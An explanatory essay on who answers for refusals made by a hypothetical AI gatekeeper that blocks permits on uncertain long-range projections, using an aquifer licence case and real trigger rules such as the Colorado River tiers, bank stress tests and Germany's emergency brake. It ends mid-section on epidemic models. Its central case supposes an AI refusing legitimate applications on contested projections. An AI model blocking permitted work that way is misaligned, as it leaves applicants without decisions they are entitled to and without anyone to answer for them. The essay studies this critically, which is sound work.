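# Accountability when an AI blocks actions on the strength of uncertain long-range model projections

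## What does it mean for an AI to block an action on a long-range projection?

An AI system blocks an action on a long-range projection when it refuses a permit, a payment or another system's request because a computer model projects harm months or decades ahead. The model may represent the climate, an epidemic, an economy or the water under a valley. The system that checks and blocks actions is the gatekeeper, and the person, firm or public body it turns away is the refused party. These refusals are hard to judge because the models often disagree and because, once the action is blocked, the harm that would have justified the refusal will normally never appear. It is therefore rarely possible to prove whether the refused party's project was safe. The problem of accountability is to decide which of the people who built, bought and configured the gatekeeper must explain the refusal, to whom,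 and what consequences they may face.

### A factory and an aquifer

In a hypothetical case, a factory asks a regional water authority for a licence to pump an aquifer, a layer of water-bearing rock, for 30 years. The licence would be worth £40 million, but if the pumping made the aquifer fail, the loss would be £500 million. The authority has given the first decision to an AI gatekeeper, which uses five groundwater models. Their estimates of the chance that the aquifer will fail during the licence differ widely.

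| Model | Chance that the aquifer fails | Weight before comparison with data | Weight after comparison with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 4% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 10% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| E | 40% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The weights express how plausible the authority's modellers find each model. The modellers first gave all five models equal weight, then compared them with data and shifted weight towards A and B. Model E, the alarming one, kept a weight of 0.05, so the modellers think it is unlikely to be right but have not ruled it out.

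The case is simpler than a real one. The factory would get most of the 40 million, while the farms and towns that share the aquifer would bear the 500 million loss, and a pound gained by one may not make up for a pound lost by another.

Someone runs the models, turns their output into an estimate of harm, compares the estimate with a threshold and refuses the factory a licence. The factory may then appeal. People make choices at every step, including the steps that software carries out.

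### From a model run to an estimate of harm

A model run produces a projection. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC (2024), which assesses climate research for 195 governments, defines a projection in its glossary as a potential future path of some quantity, conditional on assumptions that "may or may not be realised". A prediction, or forecast, is an estimate of what will in fact happen, starting from the actual state of the system. A scenario is the set of assumptions fed into the model, which gives a plausible and internally consistent account of how the driving forces might develop. In the aquifer case, the scenario is 30 years of rainfall and of farmers' demand for water, and the projection is the water level that would result. A claim that the level really will fall that far would be a prediction.

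A projection becomes a forecast as soon as somebody labels it "most likely", as the IPCC notes in its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*. In an automated chain this can happen without anyone deciding that it should. An engineer connects a model's output to a rule that expects a probability, and the system then ignores the assumptions on which the projection depends.

Climate scientists have argued over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. When the IPCC drew up new emissions scenarios around 2000, some researchers wanted probabilities, or at least a central case. The scenario developers refused because they thought technology and society were too uncertain, and too responsive to people's expectations, for such numbers to mean much. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert et al., 2024) recounts the dispute. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*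 (Marchau, Walker et al., 2019) reports a serious reply, which is that if experts will not assign probabilities, non-experts will assign their own, and worse ones. The reply is especially strong when an AI blocks actions by comparing a probability with a threshold, because that rule cannot run on a scenario alone. If the modellers don't supply the probability, whoever writes the software will.

By then the modellers have already made many choices. Marchau and colleagues trace the uncertainty in a long-term decision to the outside forces that act on a system, how the system responds to them, and the value that people put on the results. Modellers have to choose which outside forces to include. Most of the studies that forecast traffic through the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry operators' price cuts, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994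 it still did not carry the predicted number of passengers. A model of the aquifer might similarly leave out a new town or a change in what farmers grow.

A licence to pump always concerns a particular watershed, so someone also has to convert global information to local scale, a step that climate scientists call downscaling. The local result can be no better than the large model that drives it. Lempert and colleagues remark that scientists can project the planet's average temperature far more accurately than extremes of rainfall in a particular watershed.

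Modellers usually run an ensemble, a set of models or of runs, to show a range of outcomes. How they build the ensemble determines what the range covers. Repeated runs of one model from different starting conditions show the system's natural variability. Runs with altered parameters show how far the results depend on that model's settings. An ensemble of several models, like the five in the licence case, also reflects modelling teams' different ideas of how the system works. None of these reveals an error that every member shares. If all five groundwater models omit the same crack in the rock, the spread from 2 to 40 per cent does not reflect the omission, and only comparison with observations might expose it.

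The model's output then has to be translated into an estimate of harm. A model gives water levels, and a hydrologist or an official decides which level counts as "failure". An economist puts a price on the failure and, since the loss may be decades away, chooses a discount rate, which sets how much less future money counts than present money. The IPCC describes that choice as a judgement that rests on values, hidden or explicit. The figure of 500 million pounds therefore depends partly on someone's view of how much losses in the 2050s matter.

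### What the percentages mean

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances is known, from calculation or from past statistics. The chance of a house fire is a risk in this sense, because insurers have records of many houses. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which one generally cannot form such a group, because the situation "is in a high degree unique". The chance that one aquifer fails under one factory's pumping over 30 years is a matter of uncertainty, even if the software reports it to several decimal places, because there are not many copies of that aquifer to draw statistics from.

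Knight thought that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue, because the person deciding puts an opinion into the form of a fraction and treats it like any other odds. But a gatekeeper may decide thousands of cases, and Knight also allowed that even opinions show some regularity when many judgements by the same person are taken together. An authority could in principle turn some of the uncertainty into risk by checking how often its gatekeeper's "ten per cent" comes true. However, the outcomes of 30-year licences arrive long after the software has gone out of use, and refused licences produce no outcomes to check.

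Deep uncertainty is the more demanding idea, and the one planners now use. Under the standard definition, which goes back to work by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes in 2003, it exists when experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016), a paper on water planning, expressly includes disagreement over prior probabilities, which people hold before they look at new data. The column of equal weights in the licence case is a choice of prior probabilities. Treating the five models alike is less neutral than it looks, since it gives Model E the same standing as Model A only because both were on the list.

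Marchau and colleagues describe four levels of uncertainty, a classification by the policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues. At Level 1, the past is a good enough guide that nobody needs to measure the uncertainty, as with postal delivery. At Level 2, people can assign probabilities to the alternatives, as when choosing a supermarket queue. At Level 3, there are a few plausible futures but no probabilities for them, and it is sensible to choose an action that works tolerably in most of them, such as leaving an umbrella in the car. Level 4 is deep uncertainty, where either very many futures are plausible or people know only that they do not know.

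The level of the licence problem depends on which models and weights the people involved accept. If everyone accepts the last column of weights, it is a Level 2 problem and ordinary probability is enough. If the factory's hydrologist accepts the five models but thinks the weights are arbitrary, it is a Level 3 problem. If the neighbouring farmers bring in their own modellers, who reject all five models, it is a Level 4 problem. The table of numbers is the same in all three cases, so an AI that reads only the table cannot tell which level applies.

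### The threshold and the block

A blocking threshold is the estimated probability of harm above which the gatekeeper refuses an action. People have to choose this threshold, because the models don't supply it. A legislature, the authority's board, or a software supplier whose default nobody has changed may set it, and who should answer complaints about it depends on which of them did. Someone must also decide whether to compare the threshold with the weighted average of the five models' estimates, the median, or the highest. These estimates differ so much that this choice alone can determine whether the action is blocked. An authority can instead use a rule that weighs the probability against the sums at stake, or one that permits refusal on a plausible threat without an agreed probability.

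Every such rule can make two kinds of error. It can block an action that would have done no serious harm (a false block), or permit one that turns out to do serious harm (a missed harm). With the models fixed, lowering the threshold causes more false blocks, and raising it causes more missed harms. Missed harms are easier to discover. When an aquifer fails under a licensed factory, everyone can see the dry wells, and an inquiry can start from them. When the factory is blocked, the aquifer is in good condition afterwards whether the block was false or correct.

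Both terms describe what happened or would have happened, not how well anyone decided. A refusal based on careful evidence may still be a false block, and a careless permission may do no damage. The distinction matters for accountability because an authority can answer for how carefully it decided even when nobody will ever learn the outcome.

Limiting the decision to yes or no is also a choice. Marchau and colleagues contrast the "predict-then-act" approach, in which planners settle on a view of the future and pick the best policy for it, with monitoring and adapting. Under the second approach, the water authority could license five years of pumping, watch the wells and decide again. Lempert and colleagues summarise critics' further objection that predict-then-act tempts advisers to appear more confident than their evidence allows. A gatekeeper that can only accept or refuse must use predict-then-act,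 and whoever specified the software chose that approach for every later applicant.

Finally, either the software issues the refusal directly or an official signs the refusal it recommends. Under M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House budget office, an AI tool counts as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that have a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's health, safety or rights. On that wording, such a tool would remain high-impact even if an official routinely signed its recommendations. Federal agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy a high-impact tool, according to *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER).

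### Appeal, and what accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to check for than "accountability" as a general term of praise for openness and good conduct, which is how the word is often used.

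Scholars disputed the last element, and some held that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, since without it an actor merely gives out information as it pleases. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" to avoid excluding ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still be effective at getting wrongs put right. Consequences may also include a power to block or amend the actor's decision. An appeal tribunal that can overturn the water authority's refusal has that power, but a complaints desk that can only forward the factory's letter does not, though someone with the power might act on the desk's report.

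On this account, the actor is a person or an organisation, and a gatekeeper is neither. It can print reasons for a refusal, perhaps quite good ones, but it has no office, budget or reputation to lose, and its reasons can at most contribute to the explanation that somebody else must give. That could be the modellers, who chose the ensemble and the weights; the supplier, who chose the defaults; or the authority, which set the threshold and decided to use the system at all. If each can point to the next, the factory may get several explanations but find no actor to hold accountable.

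The gatekeeper is the actor here, not a forum holding the factory to account for the harm it would do. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, in that actors answer after the fact, though the prospect of having to answer also shapes what they do beforehand. The factory has not pumped anything yet, but the authority has already acted by refusing the licence. A forum can therefore make the authority answer for its evidence, weights and threshold the next day, without waiting 30 years to see what happens to the aquifer.

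### The position in late 2026

As of December 2026, no clear public example has turned up of an AI that refuses actions on its own because contested long-range models project harm. The parts exist separately. Agencies use preset rules that cut water deliveries on the Colorado River or limit what banks pay out when a projected figure crosses a threshold. Developers put guardrails on AI agents to stop forbidden actions before they run, and some researchers propose guardrails that would predict an action's consequences. Combining these rules and guardrails would not require a new invention, which is a reason to work out accountability first.

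*Astrolabes for the Anthropocene* (Stanley, 2026) observes that regulatory impact assessments, many of which use computer models, have already become gatekeepers to legislation, because the European Commission's own rules require one for new legislative proposals. People still make the decisions in this process. The tools that Stanley recommends for deeply uncertain problems are meant to help officials explore alternative futures while leaving the deliberation to them, but he still expects lawsuits over such tools.

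Eichler (2026), in *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*, describes an AI prototype that the British government tested with the councils of Barnet, Camden and Dorset. It sorts and summarises householders' planning applications for small home projects, such as lofts and extra bedrooms, and gives officers an initial assessment. The aim is to cut the average time per case from eight weeks to four. Officers make the decision.

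The lack of an example is weak evidence that no such gatekeeper exists, because outsiders see little of what agencies use. In March 2026 PEER and the Free Information Group asked the US Environmental Protection Agency for records of its use of AI in chemical assessments, including screening tools applied to seven chemicals. The agency identified two kinds of relevant record, its 2025 inventory of AI uses and its final impact assessments for high-impact tools, but withheld the assessments on the grounds that they were part of its internal deliberations. It said it had no records in 13 other categories, including its general AI rules. The groups announced an appeal in September.

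## Where do projections already trigger restrictions automatically?

A trigger rule imposes a restriction when a measured or projected number crosses a preset threshold. For example, the water authority in the licence case could refuse all new pumping whenever its models project that the aquifer will fall below a certain level. Governments have applied such rules to rivers, banks, epidemics and air traffic, mostly without AI, and people disadvantaged by them have complained, lobbied and sued.

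| Case | Number that triggers the restriction | How far ahead it looks | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado River, to the end of 2026 | Projected level of Lake Mead on 1 January | Four and a half months | Smaller water deliveries for a year |
| US bank stress tests | A bank's capital, compared with a buffer set by projected losses | Nine quarters | Limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses |
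| Germany, April to June 2021 | Measured infections per 100,000 residents | Not at all | Curfews, contact limits and closures |
| European airspace, April 2010 | Forecast presence of volcanic ash | Less than a day | Closed airspace |

None of these projections extends decades ahead, and even the bank test covers little more than two years. The cases are therefore evidence about how triggers work, but only indirect evidence about 30-year projections.

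### The August projection on the Colorado River

Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stores Colorado River water for Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico. Every month the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, publishes a 24-Month Study, which simulates reservoir levels over the next two years. Under guidelines adopted in 2007 by the Department of the Interior, which oversees the bureau, the August study determined whether the three states would face a shortage. If it projected that Lake Mead would be at or below 1,075 feet above sea level on the following 1 January, their water for the next year was cut by 333,000 acre-feet. (An acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre one foot deep, about 1,230 cubic metres.) The cut rose to 417,000 acre-feet if the projected level was below 1,050 feet, and to 500,000 if it was below 1,025. A 2019 agreement added contributions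 on top of these cuts.

The August 2025 study projected 1,055.88 feet, according to the Environmental Defense Fund statement *More Dire Colorado River Reservoir Forecasts Reinforce Urgent Need for Action* (Moran, 2025). Under the guidelines and the 2019 agreement, that projection required Arizona to give up 512,000 acre-feet in 2026, about 18 per cent of its yearly share, and Nevada to give up 21,000, or 7 per cent. Mexico gave up 80,000, or 5 per cent.

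The rule uses the "Most Probable" projection, which assumes a median inflow. The Bureau of Reclamation also publishes a dry case, most recently in its *August 2026 Probable Minimum 24-Month Study* (2026), but the dry case did not set the tiers. The 2007 guidelines had fixed the choice between the two, and no state could reopen it each August.

The modellers still had some discretion. In June 2026 the projected low point for Lake Mead fell well below the 1,020.76 feet projected a month earlier. Eric Kuhn, a retired Colorado water manager, told the Miami Herald he thought the Bureau had taken "a more conservative approach" that allowed for another dry year. June studies don't set shortages, but a similar change in an August study could trigger restrictions for a state even if the threshold stayed the same.

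Officials also had discretion. The August 2025 study automatically set the release from Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, at 7.48 million acre-feet for the year starting in October. A winter with the lowest snowpack on record followed, and from April to July the lake received only 18 per cent of its average inflow. The Bureau of Reclamation's *September 2026 Most Probable 24-Month Study* (2026) recounts that the Department used a clause it had added in 2024 to cut the release to 6 million acre-feet that spring. The Department wanted to keep the lake above 3,490 feet. Below that level, water can leave the dam only through outlets that engineers hesitate to rely on for long.

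### What replaces the tiers after 2026

The seven states on the river could not agree on new rules. In August 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) adopted a ten-year framework, under which the Department expects to issue new guidelines every two years. The Department's first set, *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), drops the Lake Mead tiers. In each of 2027 and 2028, Arizona, California and Nevada together lose a flat 1.25 million acre-feet of their normal 7.5 million, whatever the August study projects. If they carry out their own sharing agreement, Arizona gives up 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000.

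If the median projection shows Lake Mead below 1,010 feet at any time in the next 12 months, the Secretary of the Interior must now consult the states and tribes about what to do, but the projection doesn't trigger any particular cut.

At Lake Powell, projections still largely determine how much water the Bureau releases. The August study's projection for 1 October places the year in one of three ranges. In the highest, the Bureau tries a release of 8.23 million acre-feet in its model, then 8.0 and then 7.5, and starts the year with the first that keeps the lake above 3,510 feet. In the lowest range, it tries 7.0 million. If even that would take the lake too low, it postpones the decision until April and adjusts the monthly releases in the meantime. This happened straight away. The August 2026 study put Lake Powell in the lowest range, so the Bureau could say only that the release would probably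 be between 6 and 7 million acre-feet. Waiting until April lets the Bureau set the release after most of the winter's snow has fallen.

The clause that most resembles a gatekeeper's decision covers water that users have saved and stored in Lake Mead, which they can ask for back later. Provided that the states reach the necessary agreement, the guidelines let the Secretary reduce or refuse a request if, in the median projection, the delivery would take the lake below 1,000 feet that year. If the lake is already below 1,000 feet on 1 January, the Secretary has no choice, and nobody gets any stored water. It seems sensible to allow discretion only when the low level is projected, since a projection is much easier to dispute than a measurement.

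The Department gave up the old tiers partly because they had not worked well enough. In *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), its final statement on the environmental impact of the new rules, the Bureau of Reclamation writes that the 2007 guidelines gave users the predictability they needed but did not reduce the risk enough, and that reservoirs stayed low despite almost continuous emergency measures. The states knew in advance how much water they would lose at each reservoir level, but the cuts were too small for the river's actual flow.

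### Planning for a river nobody can predict

For the years up to 2060, the Bureau of Reclamation used methods designed for decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft impact statement, explains that scientists expect a drier river but do not know how much drier or how soon, and have no agreed way of assigning probabilities to the possible flows. A statement such as "Lake Powell falls too low in 20 per cent of runs" depends heavily on which runs the modellers include.

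The Bureau tested every policy in 1,200 simulated futures, made by combining 400 sequences of river flow with three sets of starting reservoir levels. It ranked the policies by the share of futures in which each met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. The modellers picked the flow sequences to cover a wide range of conditions, including some outside the historical record, and not in proportion to how likely they are. The share is therefore not a probability, and a gatekeeper should not compare it with a blocking threshold.

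The Bureau then used a machine-learning algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, to search for the river flow that best separates each policy's successes from its failures. For example, one policy would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. People who disagree about the climate can still use this result to see what they would have to believe to accept the policy. The water authority could give the factory the same kind of reason by stating how little rain, over how many years, would make the aquifer fail under the factory's pumping.

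For the final statement, the Department also tested each policy on 400 flow sequences, according to RiverWare (2026), an abstract for a meeting of users of the modelling software. But it chose a framework rather than any of the fully specified policies. The framework permits cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to the three states. The Department analysed it by modelling "representative" rules that do not bind the Department and that it may never apply.

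### Nevada's lawsuit

Nevada sued three days after the Department announced its decision, asking a federal district court to throw out both the framework and the two-year guidelines. Western Water's *Nevada takes Colorado River fight to federal court* (2026) reports that the complaint makes six legal claims and that Nevada believes the federal review left out important alternatives and impacts. Nevada's share could fall from 300,000 acre-feet to as little as 86,500 in later years, while the four upstream states face no mandatory cuts, according to Inside Climate News' *Fearing ‘catastrophic impacts’ from water cuts, Nevada sues feds* (2026). Wyoming's state engineer responded that upstream users already lose water in every drought because less reaches them.

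Nevada's cut for 2027 and 2028 is much milder, at about 17 per cent of its share. The Colorado River Board of California's *Lower Basin States Advance Plan to Deliver More Than 3.2 Million Acre-Feet* (2026) records that the three downstream states themselves proposed the total of 1.25 million acre-feet. Nevada's main grievance is therefore the discretion that the framework gives the Department for the rest of the decade, whereas under the old tiers the state could look up its worst case in a table.

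Arizona applied to join the suit in October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada's Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). By 6 November, the federal government had asked for more time to respond to Arizona (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). Anne Castle, a former Interior official, told Inside Climate News that the Department must keep running the river in the meantime and that a court is unlikely to write the operating rules itself. Even if Nevada wins, it may have to wait for the Department to make a new decision.

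### Bank dividends and an imaginary recession

Each year the US Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how large banks would fare over nine quarters in a hypothetical severe recession. It uses the results to calculate each bank's stress capital buffer, which is the projected fall in the ratio of the bank's best-quality capital to its risk-weighted assets, plus four quarters of planned dividends. The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 per cent of those assets.

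Suppose a model projects that a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12 to 9 per cent, and the bank's planned dividends equal 0.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 3-point fall plus the dividends, or 3.5 per cent. Added to the basic minimum of 4.5 per cent, this means the bank needs a ratio of 8 per cent to pay out freely. (The largest banks need more.) If its actual ratio slips to 7.5 per cent, it has used part of the buffer and may pay out no more than 60 per cent of a measure of its recent income, without any official having to decide this. The limit drops to 40 per cent, then 20, then zero as the buffer shrinks further.

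The Federal Reserve exercises its discretion earlier, when it designs the hypothetical recession and the models. A bank can ask it to reconsider the buffer, and these requests occasionally succeed. In 2024 the Federal Reserve lowered Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 per cent, and in 2025 it lowered Morgan Stanley's from 5.1 to 4.3 per cent. But the Federal Reserve reviews its own calculations, and for years the banks could not see the full models they were disputing.

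In December 2024 several trade groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Federal Reserve in a federal court in Ohio, arguing that it was setting binding requirements with undisclosed models and without the public consultation the law requires. The Federal Reserve had announced the day before that it would seek comment on its models, and in October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and its scenarios. In February 2026 it froze the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones after considering public comments.

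There is a reasonable case for keeping the model secret. A bank that knows how the model works can buy assets that score well, whether or not they are safe, and if many banks do this, they will all be exposed to the same error. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, opposed the 2025 proposal partly for this reason. I expect the same dispute over any AI that can block actions, because an applicant needs the model to contest a refusal but can also use it to make the next application look better than it is.

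### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's "federal emergency brake" of April 2021 imposed restrictions automatically based on recorded infections, not projections. If a district's seven-day total exceeded 100 new coronavirus infections per 100,000 residents for three days in a row, restrictions began there two days later. They included a night-time curfew, limits on private meetings and the closure of many shops and leisure venues. Above 165, schools had to stop most classroom teaching. The restrictions ended after five working days in a row below the relevant threshold. Local officials could not exempt a district on the grounds that, for instance, its infections came from one factory.

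Until then the states and districts had imposed most restrictions through their own regulations and orders, which people could challenge in the administrative courts. Some had won, including in Lower Saxony, where courts rejected a curfew in the Hanover region that same month. The brake took effect directly under an act of the federal parliament, which German administrative courts cannot strike down. They could still rule on whether the brake applied to a particular person, but anyone who thought its curfew unconstitutional had to persuade the Federal Constitutional Court. Many people tried, including members of parliament from the liberal Free Democrats.

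The Constitutional Court refused to suspend the curfew in May 2021. In November it upheld the curfew, the contact limits and the school closures, and accepted that parliament could impose them directly by statute. The judges gave parliament some latitude in assessing the danger where the science was uncertain. By then the brake had already expired, at the end of June. Parliament had also changed the main indicator for later measures from infections to hospital admissions, which better reflect the strain on the health service once many people are vaccinated.

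This episode is a reason to doubt that fixed rules bring accountability. Everyone could see the number, the threshold and the consequence of crossing it, yet the rule was harder to challenge than the vaguer local orders it replaced.

### Volcanic ash over Europe

When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, international guidance told pilots to avoid all volcanic ash. This was sensible, because in 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet had lost power in all four engines after flying through ash. The British Met Office ran a model of how the ash would spread, and national authorities closed the airspace where it predicted ash. Airlines cancelled some 100,000 flights in about a week.

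The airlines objected that governments were relying on a computer model instead of measurements. Lufthansa, KLM and British Airways flew test flights, which returned without apparent damage. These few flights made the zero limit hard to defend, though they covered only chosen routes and could not show that all the closed airspace was safe. On 20 April, five days after the closures began, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority adopted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, which engine makers had accepted. In May it allowed flights in up to 4 milligrams under extra conditions.

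Under zero tolerance, forecasters had to say where there was ash. The new limit meant they also had to say how much, which depends on how fast the volcano is emitting it, and that rate is difficult to measure during an eruption. A more reasonable threshold may need a better model than a crude threshold does.

### Fixed triggers and case-by-case discretion

The usual argument for a fixed trigger is that it treats like cases alike and protects officials from pressure at the worst moment. The Colorado tiers partly support this. Arizona knew years ahead how much water it would lose under a projection of 1,055 feet, and could work on storing water instead of lobbying every August. Under the new framework, it has to bargain again every two years.

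But when a fixed rule is wrong, it is wrong in every case it covers. The zero limit for ash was too strict for thousands of flights at once, and the Colorado cuts were too small for almost two decades. The ash limit was corrected faster, in less than a week, because airlines were losing money by the hour and could send up an aircraft to test the claim. Banks cannot test the projections used to restrict them, because the recession in question never takes place. A factory refused a 30-year licence is in much the same position, and has less money than a bank to contest the decision.

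A fixed trigger moves discretion to the people who choose the scenario, the inflow or the indicator, and they are often less visible than a minister who signs an order. For accountability, this shift matters more than the choice between rules and discretion. If a water authority publishes its threshold but lets a contractor adjust the model, the factory knows the threshold but not the adjustments, which are more important.

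On this evidence I would let a short-range projection impose a restriction automatically if the authority reruns it often and can soon compare it with what happened. For a projection of several decades, the duty to consult at 1,010 feet is a better pattern than the old tiers. Consultation takes time and can end without agreement, as the states' talks did, so someone must still have the power to make the final decision.

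AI plays only a small part in these cases. An article on the water blog Coyote Gulch (2025) says the Bureau tested Colorado strategies "with the help of artificial intelligence". The algorithm the Bureau names in its appendix sorts simulated futures into successes and failures, using one flow statistic at a time. It does not set cuts or refuse requests. The Federal Reserve's stress tests rest mainly on conventional statistical and accounting models, the Met Office's ash forecasts came from a physical simulation, and the German brake needed only a count of infections.

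## How accurate have long-range models been?

Climate models have projected average global temperature well over periods as long as a 30-year water licence. Epidemic models lose much of their accuracy within a month, and economists' spring forecasts have missed almost every recession of the following year. The triggers on the Colorado River and in the bank stress tests use projections that extend little more than two years ahead, so these three fields offer better evidence on how far an authority can trust a projection that runs for decades.

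An error rate means little by itself, so researchers compare a model's accuracy with that of a naive forecast that requires no model, such as "the temperature will not change" or "next week will bring as many deaths as this week". If the model is no more accurate than the naive forecast, an authority has no good reason to block an action because of the model's projections.

### Global temperature

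Most climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into a three-dimensional grid and calculate, in short time steps, how heat, air and water move between the cells. Most clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas and adjust the settings until the model reproduces the known climate reasonably well. Then they feed in a scenario of future greenhouse gases, which upset the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it radiates. Climate scientists call the size of that imbalance the forcing. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Some of the earliest models had no grid and just calculated how warm the planet would have to become to radiate the extra energy away.

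*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from between 1970 and 2001 with the warming measured from each one's publication until 2017, or until the model run ended if that came first. A projection passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Ten passed, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

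A projection can fail this test because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because emissions differed from what the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided the change in temperature by the change in forcing, then multiplied by 3.7 to get the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would imply. They did this for each model, using its assumed forcing, and for the real world, using estimates of the actual forcing. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

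In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published the best-known projection in the set. Its middle scenario, which they considered perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27 per cent faster than it did, largely because of methane and halocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so as a rough estimate the model itself overestimated warming by a fifth, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

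The correction can also lower a model's score. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming, a 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 for temperature alone, but only 0.41 after the correction. The model ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made it too sensitive, and counted only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. These errors had cancelled out in the temperature projection. The average score for all 17 projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

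This is a good record, but the 17 projections are not 17 independent tests. Three come from Hansen's 1988 model, and all 17 concern the same planet over overlapping years. One of the four authors works at the NASA institute that built that model, but the team has published its data and code for others to check. The longest comparisons cover 40 years, a decade longer than the factory's licence.

### Local rainfall and tipping points

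Global temperature is unusually easy to project because the planet must radiate about as much energy as it absorbs in the long run, and averaging over its whole surface cancels out most local weather. The world has recently warmed by roughly 0.2°C a decade, while natural variation typically shifts the average by about 0.1°C from year to year, so the trend shows up within a decade or two.

Rain in one valley depends on shifting winds, on mountains and on storms that may be smaller than a grid cell. It also varies far more. Suppose rainfall over the aquifer typically varies by 20 per cent from year to year, and a model projects the next 30 years to be 6 per cent drier on average than the last 30. If each year's rainfall is independent, chance alone will typically make two 30-year averages differ by about 5 per cent (20 × √(2/30)). So even when the licence expired, rain gauge records would not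 clearly show whether the model had been right.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system changes greatly and may not recover. For example, an ice sheet could collapse, or the Atlantic currents that warm Europe could. Scientists can compare their models with instrument records of gradual warming, but they have no such records of a collapse like these. A small error in a model's settings may barely change the projected global temperature but shift the projected date of a collapse by decades, or determine whether the model projects one at all.

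Aquifers can also have thresholds: if the water level falls far enough, layers of clay can compact and permanently lose some of their capacity to store water. The factory's case therefore involves both local rainfall and a possible tipping point, and the models' good record on global temperature is little reason to trust them on either.

### AI models of weather and climate

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they need far less computing power than physical models. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office explains in Tandon (2026), *Experts*, that they predict the next few hours, then repeatedly feed their predictions back in to forecast up to two weeks ahead. Climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) writes in *AI and climate modeling update* that the leading AI models, including Google's and the European weather centre's, match the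 physical models and sometimes beat them on short-term measures.

Forecasters can test these models every day on weather much like the training data, but nobody can test them this way on the climate of the 2050s. Researchers can instead change the conditions artificially and see whether a model responds sensibly. According to Schmidt, a project called AIMIP did this with AI models of the atmosphere by raising all ocean temperatures by the same amount. The results varied widely between models and were mostly unreliable, although the models were good at short-range forecasts.

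Schmidt's explanation is that the AI models learn correlations rather than physics. For example, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's. If the ocean suddenly warms, a model that relies on this pattern will predict little change in the air temperature, whereas a physical model would predict warming. Early results suggest that training on simulations with almost random ocean temperatures might help AI models distinguish causes from correlations. For now, they do not respond to carbon dioxide at all, and Schmidt concludes that none is a real climate model yet.

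A safer use of AI is to imitate a physical climate model with less computation, because researchers can check the results against the original model. A water authority could then run many more simulations of its valley. But an accurate imitation also reproduces the original's errors about rainfall, so running a thousand simulations instead of ten may not make the projections more accurate.

### How epidemic models work and how fast they fail

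A compartmental model of an epidemic sorts people into groups, in the simplest case susceptible, infectious and recovered, and calculates how many move between groups each day. Suppose a town has 1,000 infectious people, each of whom would infect 0.3 others a day if everyone were susceptible. If 90 per cent of the town is still susceptible, they infect 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 270 people that day. If people stay infectious for eight days on average, about 125 recover that day, so the number of infectious people grows by about 145.

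Over eight days each infectious person would infect 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 others in a fully susceptible town, a figure epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number. Because growth compounds, a small error in this number soon produces a large error in the projection. If the true rate were 0.33 infections a day instead of 0.3, then after 30 days of early growth the town would have more than twice as many infectious people as projected.

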